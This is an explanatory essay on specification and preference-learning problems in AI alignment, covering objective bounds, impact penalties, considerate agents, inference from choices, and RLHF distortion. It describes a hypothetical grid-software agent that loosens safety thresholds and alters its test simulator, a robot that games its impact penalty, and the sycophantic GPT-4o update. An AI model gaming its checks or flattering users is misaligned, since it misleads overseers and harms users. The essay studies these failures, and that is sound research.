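The left side is the number of bits of information the objective r̂ contains about the designer's true preferences r*. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the result from the best unrelated goal. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which here measures how far apart two probabilities are. It roughly tracks how much information it takes to pick out one safe outcome. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, that a capable system could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these averages. When p is small, many safe outcomes turn out to be impossible, so the objective needs a long list of alternatives.

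Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If its objective counts outages and passed simulation tests, the agent could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. A designer who spots this can correct the objective, but she can't foresee every other way it might go wrong. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the agent might need millions or billions of outcomes specified.

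Those numbers are illustrative, and the bound can be far smaller. If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits. That gives a minimum of 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photos. The bound becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share the same value, but people generalise much more freely. Anyone who knows that the residents hate lorries at four in the morning can guess that they also hate them at three. The theorem also assumes that the system understands its environment and fully optimises its objective. Developers often stop training early and deploy models with fixed parameters, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when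 such systems are safe. Their result helps explain how an incomplete objective could become dangerous as systems improve, but it is less useful for predicting when that will happen.

They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about the designer's preferences can be useful if the system doesn't optimise too hard. For any limit on the number of bits, some objective and some moderate amount of optimisation will improve on the current value, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. In the content example, the system should stop at (5, 5, 5, 5). Developers already restrain models by keeping them close to an earlier version or ending training early, but the theorem doesn't specify where to stop. Finding that point in the content example would mean measuring diversity and well-being, which the proxy leaves out.

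### Updating the objective

One remedy is to change the objective as the world changes. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version, the human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and then keeps the robot's objective, replaces it or switches the robot off. This guarantees nothing if the robot can be wasteful, because it might destroy much of something the human values for a tiny gain in its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a listed one.

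With that assumption, the human should list the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Small gains in the proxy will then also raise her utility. She must check again before the world changes too much, so the robot can't work much faster than she can react. In the content example, she would list revenue and engagement at the start and stop the robot when all four attributes reached 5.

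But this human already knows everything she cares about and how much each part matters at the moment. She only lacks a way to put it all into one objective. A dispatcher who has never heard of the care home could update the planner every week and never add it. Marklund and colleagues also favour continual updating, partly through questions to the designer, but the designer may not know about the home either. Repeatedly asking the people affected while the system is in use is more likely to reveal what is missing.

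### Penalising impact

Another approach is to stop the system from changing whatever its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But this restriction can also prevent improvement. In the content example, holding diversity and well-being at 6.8 would leave no room to improve revenue and engagement overall, so the total would remain at 17.6 instead of rising to 20. If the human combined the restriction with regular updates and listed only the most and least sensitive attributes each time, the robot would eventually reach the best possible state.

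A real system can't hold something constant if it doesn't know about it. Researchers have therefore tried penalising change in general. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the usual form:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec is the reward the designer specified, and b is a baseline, such as the state the world would be in had the system done nothing. The function d measures how far the actual state s is from that baseline, and λ sets the size of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a measure based on how many states the system can no longer reach compared with the baseline. An irreversible change, such as breaking a vase, therefore receives a larger penalty than one the system can undo.

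The baseline can also cause problems. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the baseline is a world where the robot never acted, the robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to close a door that the robot opened on its way out. Doing nothing is also not a safe baseline for a system driving a car on a motorway.

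An impact penalty is attractive because it doesn't need a list of affected people. But *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) notes that avoiding side effects is only a stand-in for avoiding harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces more waste but only harmless gases. Adjusting the penalty's weight, λ, doesn't help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a smaller one still treats all waste alike. To choose the less harmful reaction, the controller needs to know what the waste would do to the people and wildlife nearby.

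These penalties also rest on the assumption that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. The current arrangement may suit the shops but not the care home. If lorries already pass the home every night, a penalty for changing the present situation would discourage the planner from rerouting them.

### Agents that consider others

A third approach rewards a system directly for leaving other people well off. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, added a term to the reward that an agent receives when it finishes its task:

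α₁ · (the agent's own reward) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible value function, which gives the future reward that someone could expect if the agent left the world in state s′. P(V) is the probability the agent assigns to that value function, and γ discounts later rewards. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ determine how much the agent's own reward and other people's future rewards count. When α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

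One test of the idea used a simple grid world where two agents each had to build a box but shared one factory key. In one experiment, the agents acted at the same time and the second followed fixed rules. An indifferent first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second was stuck and scored −123. With a small caring coefficient (α₂), the first agent spent one extra step returning the key. It scored −25 and the second agent scored −33, so the first gave up 1 point and the second gained 90. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent let the second go ahead and their scores switched. This shifted points from the first agent to the second but left the total at −58.

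Too much consideration for one party can also harm another. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) retells an example in which three agents want to reach an exit and the shortest path crosses Alice's garden. She loses 20 points whenever someone tramples her flowers. An agent that gives her interests no weight crosses the garden, and one that weighs them equally with its own goes around. One that weighs them ten times as heavily as its own gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too.

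Another version tries to preserve other people's ability to act. The system needs a list of things others might want to do, such as cooking in a shared kitchen, and the states from which they can begin each one. Its reward is higher if it finishes in a state where they can still do the things they are likely to attempt. This requires less information than the first version, since the system doesn't have to know how much each activity is worth to anyone. But some interests, such as sleeping undisturbed, aren't activities that a person sets out to do. A resident can still go to bed at ten if lorries will wake her at four, so the reward doesn't reflect the disturbance.

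In their most general form, these methods don't require information about who the other people are or how many there are. They do require a reasonable set of possible value functions or activities, and Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how to obtain one. They suggest observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, any of which could miss the same people as before. They also considered a cautious variant that judges each final state by the worst result under any value function with a nonzero probability. This would protect the care home even if the planner assigned a very low probability to anyone nearby minding the noise. But if none of the planner's value functions includes a person trying to sleep, the worst case will look fine.

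## What one person's choices do and do not reveal

A system that lists the care home still has to find out what the residents value, and most systems infer this from choices. People's choices reveal a lot about them, but a record of those choices leaves out why people made them and often what else they could have chosen. The system has to fill those gaps with assumptions.

### From choices to utilities

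Nobody picks the better option every time, so most methods assume that people choose noisily. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes the most common model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βu). Here u is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the best option. With only two options, A and B, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula:

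P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u(A) − u(B))))

A developer who has watched someone choose can run the formula backwards. If the person picks A a share p of the time, then

u(A) − u(B) = (1/β) × ln(p / (1 − p))

If the shopkeeper who books early deliveries picks the early slot on nine mornings out of ten and β is 1, the early slot is worth about 2.2 units more to her than the late one. If she picks it on six mornings out of ten, the gap is only about 0.4. If she picks it every morning, the estimated gap is infinite, so the developer has to cap it.

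The formula can't separate how much she cares from how carefully she chooses. A gap of 2.2 with a β of 1 produces the same bookings as a gap of 22 with a β of 0.1. In the second case she cares ten times as much but books in a hurry. The usual Bradley-Terry model sets β to 1 for everyone, which assumes that everyone chooses equally carefully. That assumption could do serious harm when a system weighs her interests against other people's.

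### What else goes into a choice

The shopkeeper's bookings may come from habit rather than from what she values on reflection. A longer record won't help, because more habitual bookings only make the estimate of her habit more precise.

*Full-Stack Alignment* lists other things that get mixed up with values in the data, including impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and passing fads. Ignorance has a similar effect, since a person who doesn't know that the early lorry wakes the neighbours can't take that into account.

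Some economists try to correct data on people's choices by leaving out those made under conditions such as addiction. Others try to work out what people would prefer with full information and no biases. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that both methods depend on judgements from outside the data. A list of someone's cigarette purchases doesn't show which ones to ignore, or how much information counts as full.

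A ranking also omits the reasons behind it, and a system needs those reasons when circumstances change. If the shopkeeper books early because her fish has to be on ice before she opens, she will still need an early delivery after the company redesigns its booking form. If she books early only because the form lists that slot first, a new form might change her choice, and she may be just as happy with noon.

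*Full-Stack Alignment* proposes "thick models of value", which would represent what people value along with their reasons and social setting. By its own account, these are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations. But one of its arguments applies even to developers who don't want to use them. A developer can't ask someone to make every possible comparison, and choosing which ones to ask about requires some prior idea of what values are. To learn whether someone values integrity, for example, the developer has to know to ask about telling the truth when a lie would be kinder.

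Many researchers use preferences without discussing any of this. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them.

These figures probably overstate how common the practice is across the field. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cited four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback, so the sample was bound to over-represent preference methods. The sample also stops at 2024. The annotators agreed about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is only modestly better than chance.

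### Options the person never had

A choice is informative only when compared with the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a robot watching someone buy peanuts. The shop sells an expensive packet with flashy packaging and a cheap, dull one that contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes she saw both and concludes that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

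Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the cheap packet 2 units more than the flashy one, or the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry formula with β at 1, a shopper who saw both packets would buy the flashy one with a probability of 0.88 if she preferred it and 0.12 if she didn't. If the robot assumes she saw both, it becomes 88% confident that she prefers the flashy packet after she buys it once, and 98% confident after she buys it twice. But if she saw only the flashy packet, she would have bought it whichever one she preferred, so the robot should have stayed at 50%.

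A route planner could make the same error about the care home. If the residents never move out, it might infer that they don't mind the noise, when in fact no other home nearby has a free room.

Freedman and colleagues tested this kind of error in four small simulated worlds, each a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person took the best available route, and a robot inferred from it how much the person disliked lava and long journeys. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes the person could have taken. "Regret" is how much worse the robot performed than it would have if it had known the correct set of routes. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

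| Options the robot assumed | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.228 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did no harm. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In one example, the person had only bad routes to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot thought the person could also have taken other routes, all of them shorter and with less lava, so it concluded that the person wanted a long walk through lava when the person wanted the opposite.

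Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options. This would make the case in the last row less likely, but it wouldn't have prevented the supermarket robot's mistake, which was to assume an option the shopper didn't know she had. Freedman and colleagues also picked most of the option sets at random, as they acknowledge, whereas people overlook options systematically.

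This problem is smaller for chatbots, because a rater who compares two answers has both in front of her. But if she skims a long answer and misses a false claim in it, she has not compared the answers the developer thinks she compared.

### How people turn wants into actions

A system can't work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone, even if it knows every option she has and can predict all of her choices perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

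They describe a person using a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a "planner" p, which covers everything that turns wants into actions, including her biases and mistakes. Her behaviour π is the result of the two together:

p(R) = π

The system sees only π. This is a bit like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out what they are. They could be 3 and 4, or 2 and 6, or −3 and −4. In the same way, at least three explanations fit every booking the shopkeeper makes:

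- She wants early deliveries and is good at getting what she wants.
- She wants late deliveries and reliably does the opposite of what she wants.
- She doesn't want anything in particular and books early automatically.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can be paired with some planner (a way of choosing actions based on rewards) that produces the behaviour a system has observed in a person. More observations can't reveal which reward function is the right one, since the argument already assumes that the system knows the person's behaviour completely.

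Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce each explanation, and found that preferring the simplest doesn't resolve the ambiguity. A program for the third explanation needs little more than a description of her behaviour. A program for the second is almost no longer than one for the first, because it only has to reverse both the reward function and the planner.

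The true explanation of a person's choices is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to include her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the true explanation is longer is a conjecture. The rest of the argument is proven, but the proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could make any explanation short.

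Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. We make such assumptions all the time. When a friend runs for a train and misses it, we assume he wanted to catch it. Asking people what they want doesn't remove the need for assumptions, since the system must still decide how far to trust the answer. People's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

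This result only rules out learning what people want with no assumptions about how they choose. It leaves open how much a few sensible assumptions would help. Armstrong and Mindermann call the result "no reason for despair".

### How accurate the assumptions must be

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a slightly wrong model of human choice can do. In the worst case, for tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering, a model can be almost exactly right about how a person behaves in every situation and still lead to a large error about what the person wants. However small the difference between the modeled and actual behavior, the squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value.

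To prove this, they invented a very strange person. They took the exact actions in the data and changed the person's behaviour only there. Such a person might be very likely to turn the wheel by 10 degrees but not by 10.01. Hong and colleagues think real people are unlikely to behave like this, and they proved a more reassuring result for better-behaved choices:

average of ‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of D(true choices ‖ assumed choices)

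Here θ* is the person's true preferences and θ̂ is the system's estimate of them. D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the person's true choices and the assumed ones, averaged over the situations the person actually meets. The constant c roughly reflects how much each choice narrows down what the person might want. Halving D halves the upper limit on the squared error in the estimated preferences.

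The result requires that choices respond to preferences in an orderly way. For instance, someone who picks chocolate over vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla when she comes to like chocolate more. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where this seemingly obvious condition fails.

They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The system had to infer the pad's location from how people flew. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a system that assumed they were expert pilots would infer the wrong location. The estimate improved as the researchers made the assumed pilot more like the real players.

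In the experiment, the researchers knew where the pad was, an advantage developers rarely have. The bound also depends on how closely the assumed model matches the way a person really chooses, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that we can't determine this from behaviour alone. A better model of human choice will usually give better estimates of what people want, but we need other evidence to know that the model is better.

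### Forced choices and kidney patients

In most comparisons, people have to choose one option even if they would rather not. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, tested how this affects their answers. They gave 122 people 15 questions about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. About half had to choose a patient, while the rest could flip a coin instead.

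Participants who could flip a coin did so 30% of the time. Without the coin flips, 89% of this group's votes went to the more popular patient. Counting each flip as half a vote for each patient lowered that share to 77%. Among participants who had to choose, the share was 83%, and both differences from this figure are unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). If indecision simply meant that the patients were about equal, either way of handling the flips would have matched the forced choices.

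McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker, but when they could flip a coin, most did. If 95% of people choose the lighter drinker, the Bradley-Terry formula converts this into a gap of 2.9 units. The formula equates wider agreement with stronger preference, so a tiny difference that nearly everyone notices can look very important.

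A second study compared several theories of indecision. Some people seemed to hesitate when the patients were similar, and others when both patients had a strong claim. The standard logistic model gave the best predictions for only five of the 106 participants who sometimes flipped a coin. No other model worked for everyone either, and each one had only 20 answers per person to learn from.

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) looked at the reasoning behind such answers. In 2024, they interviewed 20 members of the US public, who imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which facts about a patient should matter and then compared three pairs of patients. The descriptions included the years of life each patient would gain, their dependents, time on the waiting list and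 any serious crimes.

Participants often gave different reasons for caring about the same fact. Some thought it was fairer for patients who had waited longest to go first. Others counted waiting time only from about five years, because they had heard that people on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Both groups might choose a patient who has waited seven years over one who has waited one year. But if the patients have waited one year and four years, the first group would choose the one who has waited four, while the second group would see no relevant difference. A system that learned only from the first comparison couldn't determine which rule to apply to the second.

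Half the participants used thresholds like this or other rules that a simple weighted score can't represent. Six said they were unsure of some judgements, and four changed their minds during the interview, which also causes problems for a system that records only one answer.

Twenty participants are too few to show how common such reasoning is. Keswani and colleagues also chose two of the three comparisons because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers to them, so participants may have been less sure than usual. People can also be wrong about why they made a choice. Even so, the interviews uncovered rules that would be very hard to spot in a list of the options participants chose.

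### What people ask for and what they reward

Researchers can also ask people directly what they want from an AI system. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyses 1,500 answers to a survey of English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries. Respondents were asked to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should and shouldn't behave.

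Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of people, and fewer than a quarter mentioned any other single value. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views. So two people who both asked for the truth could disagree about which of two answers provided it. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, and a choice between two answers can't express that distinction.

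The answers averaged only 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as what came to mind first. The 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want a model that lies to them. Sorting the answers also took some judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (κ = 0.49).

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that current methods must be failing to identify what people want, because models still make things up despite this demand for accuracy. This doesn't quite follow, since a developer could know that users want the truth and still be unable to build a model that is always accurate.

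Better evidence comes from a deployed system. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

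Early tests had given little warning, because users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. A thumbs-up only records that someone liked an answer when she read it. People often like agreement, so she may approve of an answer that supports an impulsive plan and regret it a week later, after acting on the plan. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so we can't attribute the whole problem to the ratings. But they are a clear example of how a system can learn what pleases people in the moment and miss what they want on reflection.

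### The case for preference data

Despite these problems, preference data is fairly cheap to collect, because picking the better of two answers takes much less work than writing a good one or sitting through an interview. Even so, Smart and colleagues found that some researchers now consider human raters too expensive and use language models instead.

Choices also come in a standard form, so a developer can collect them from thousands of people and use some to check a model's predictions about the rest. McElfresh and colleagues discovered in this way that the standard model fitted so few of their participants. Twenty interviews can suggest why a model might be wrong, but they are a poor way to measure how often it fails. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that training on human comparisons has also led models to produce more answers that people prefer and fewer harmful ones.

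The most serious argument for using preference data is that ignoring it can be paternalistic. If a developer disregards the shopkeeper's bookings because he thinks they reflect habit rather than her values, he may be replacing her judgement with his own. She might have good reasons for wanting an early delivery that she has never told anyone, and it is hard to see why a software company should decide which of her wishes are authentic.

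This is a good reason to be careful about overruling people, but it doesn't make preference data neutral. The developer has already decided which options to show her, whether she can decline to choose, and what to infer about her utility from her choice. Each of those decisions can misrepresent her as badly as a theory about her true values could.

An AI system should decide how far to trust a person's choice based on what that person could have known. A shopkeeper who has tried both delivery slots for a month knows better than any developer which one suits her. But a patient comparing two answers about her medication may have no way to tell which is true. If she picks the false one because it sounds more confident, a system that learns to give her more such answers is not respecting her wishes.

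## What is lost when many people's answers are pooled

A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons, and standard RLHF fits a single set of scores to them as though one person had made them all. When people want different things, the scores can be wrong even if every rater understands the options and answers honestly.

### A user who may not exist

Suppose a chatbot can answer a common question in style A or style B. Three quarters of its users give A a utility of 0.6 and B a utility of 0.5. The remaining quarter find A useless (0) and B ideal (1). Average utility is 0.45 for A and 0.625 for B, so B does more good overall.

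The developer sees only which answer people pick. Suppose they choose noisily, as in the Bradley-Terry model, with a reliability β of 10. The majority then pick A 73% of the time and the minority almost never do. A's share of all the comparisons is

0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.55

The reward model has to fit that 55% with one pair of scores, so it puts A about 0.02 above B. Nobody in the population has that preference, since the majority prefer A by 0.1 and the minority prefer B by 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the person these scores fit a "mythical" user. RLHF then trains the chatbot to give the answer that user prefers, which is A.

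B has the higher average utility whenever the minority make up more than 9% of users, but at this β it wins most comparisons only if they make up at least about 32%. Between those two figures, B loses most comparisons even though the minority care enough about it to outweigh everyone else.

### Why noisy choices help

The outcome depends heavily on how noisy people's choices are:

| β | Majority who pick A | Minority who pick A | A's overall share | Winner |
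|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 26.9% | 46.1% | B |
| 5 | 62.2% | 0.7% | 46.9% | B |
| 10 | 73.1% | about 0% | 54.8% | A |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 75% | A |

Less reliable raters lead to the better answer because how often they pick each option shows how much they care. People who never make mistakes reveal only which option they prefer, so someone who slightly prefers A and someone who desperately wants it both pick A every time. When choices are noisy, the first person often picks B and the second rarely does.

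This information fades as the gap between the options grows. At β = 10, a person who prefers B by 0.5 picks it 99.3% of the time and a person who prefers it by 1 picks it 99.995% of the time, a difference that is nearly invisible in the data. At β = 1, the same two people would pick B 62% and 73% of the time. If the probability of picking an option rose in a straight line with the gap, the share of comparisons that A won would show which answer had the higher average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight for small gaps but flattens for large ones, which reduces the influence of people with the most at stake.

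Noise also increases the number of comparisons the developer needs. At β = 0.1, A would win 49.6% of comparisons, and the developer would need about 50,000 of them to reliably distinguish this from a tie. The noise is also informative only if it depends on how much people care, so a rater who clicks at random adds no information about anyone.

### How large the loss can be

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the highest average utility a developer could achieve knowing everyone's utilities, divided by the average utility the training method achieves with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means nothing is lost. In the example at β = 10, it is 0.625 / 0.45, or about 1.4. A method's overall distortion is the highest it could produce for any population whose utilities all lie between 0 and 1.

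RLHF scores individual answers, while Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) looks for a mix of answers that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any other mix. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent this cycle, but NLHF can handle it by giving each answer a third of the time. According to a result cited in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), the probability of such a cycle approaches one as the number of raters grows, if their preferences can take any form.

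The bounds use the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large. Developers usually require the trained model to stay close to the original one, so Gölz and colleagues give bounds with and without this constraint:

| Method | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At most D²; at least about β for large β | Can grow exponentially with β |
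| NLHF | D | D |

If, 1% of the time, people pick an answer they value least over one they value most, β is about 4.6. NLHF's distortion is then at most 2.34, so it achieves at least 43% of the best possible average utility. Without the constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most about 5.5.

No method can guarantee a distortion below D if each person makes only one comparison. To see why, suppose that 2.3% of people give one answer a utility of 1 and all others 0, while everyone else gives that answer 0 and the others 0.01. At β = 4.6, people's choices split evenly between every pair of answers, so the data can't be used to identify the first answer, even though its average utility is more than twice that of any other.

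RLHF can do much worse with the constraint because its scores may be least accurate for the answers that the constraint leaves available. In one example, raters nearly always compare answers *a* and *b* with a popular answer, *c*, and hardly ever with each other. Most people like *c* best and mildly prefer *a* to *b*, but a tiny minority love *b*. That minority can give *b* slightly more wins against *c* than *a* gets, so *b* receives the higher score. If the original model almost never produces *c*, the constraint prevents RLHF from selecting *c*, and it selects *b* even though *a* has a far higher average utility. When the pairs that raters compare aren't sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit.

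These are worst cases, and the loss in a real population may be far smaller. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues traced the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model tends to produce. They found that without this mismatch, the distortion of a version of RLHF with capped rewards grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid much of the danger by asking raters to compare answers from the model it is about to train.

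Even a system with low distortion could do well on average while serving some subgroups of users badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that NLHF's guarantee doesn't extend to these subgroups.

### Hidden context

Disagreement between raters is one case of a broader problem that Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell call hidden context in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023). Hidden context is any information that affects people's feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what she was told to judge, and what she knew that was missing from the system's data.

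Their main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so RLHF trains the assistant to mention the grant less often. This spares most users a small inconvenience, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. The reward model is given the questions and answers but not each user's family income, which would explain the disagreement.

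Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to another option from the pool they compare, so its rank can depend on which other options are in the pool.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. Raising one answer's share of the pool from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two comes first, although nobody's preferences have changed. To see how often this could happen with real opinions, they estimated political groups' utilities from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. In 20% of the questions, a different mix of options could change the Borda ranking.

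Borda counts can also favour answers that nobody likes very much. In another of their examples, a third of users love long summaries, a third love short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium summaries have the highest Borda count.

More data can't fix these errors if the comparisons are anonymous. In the earlier example, A won 55% of comparisons although B was better on average. A population in which everybody slightly preferred A, by about 0.02, would produce the same 55%. B is the right answer for the first population and A for the second, but no number of anonymous comparisons can distinguish the two populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved this for people who choose without noise. Shirali and colleagues extended the proof to any model in which the probability of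 a choice changes smoothly with the gap in utility.

Preference learning still ranks options by average utility if people's disagreements amount to the same kind of random variation for every option. Reducing the influence of extreme preferences can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Reducing their influence helps when a few zealots want to control what everyone else sees, but it also hurts the students who need the grant.

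### Who does the rating

So far, the raters have been a fair sample of the users. In practice, preference data often come from a small group. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, compare three public datasets, including Community Alignment, which they collected themselves:

| | Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | PRISM | Community Alignment |
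|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Most of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset came from 28 people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) aimed to include more people. It recruited English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the census in the UK and the US. It focuses on controversial topics, gives raters no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

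For the Community Alignment dataset, raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India each chose among four answers. Zhang and colleagues had first run a separate survey of 15,000 people, with a nationally representative sample from each of these countries. Survey participants read everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel, and picked the answer they liked best. Most of the answers varied along two scales from research on world values, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

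People within each country disagreed a great deal, but the pattern of disagreement was similar across countries. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the requests were everyday and non-political, since the same scales do show differences between countries in surveys on topics such as religion and abortion. For everyday requests, a separate model for each country would probably miss most of the disagreement.

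They also tested 21 language models on the same requests. In English, nearly all the models gave answers that leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and these matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The figure leaves out cases where participants chose an ordinary answer from Meta's Llama model over the three written to express particular values, so it may exaggerate how poorly the models served people. The models tested, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind today's.

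This uniformity limits what raters can express. Suppose a grieving person wants a chatbot to acknowledge her faith. If all the answers she compares are secular, her choice can't show what she wants. When Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. When they told the model to write four answers that represent diverse values, 60% of the sets included one.

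The difference also affected training. Using PRISM's prompts, Zhang and colleagues tried to train models towards each end of the two scales, with GPT-4o as the rater. Models trained on PRISM's original answers barely changed, even though 21 different models had written those answers. Models trained on the deliberately varied answers beat their original versions in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because an AI did the rating, the test shows what models can learn from the answers, not how human raters would have judged them.

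Even Community Alignment covers only five countries, none of them in Africa or East Asia. It also samples only possible users, so a perfectly balanced panel could still miss people like the care home's residents, and some people cannot be sampled at all.

### What better pooling costs

The easiest improvement is to record which comparisons came from the same person. If everyone compared A and B twice, about 40% of people in the divided population at β = 10 would pick A both times, compared with only 30% in the population where everybody slightly prefers A. Shirali and colleagues use such paired answers to estimate how much people disagree and to partly correct the training. The correction is approximate, and it would fail if people remembered their first answer and repeated it. Linking people's answers also makes it easier to identify them, especially if the dataset includes detailed profiles.

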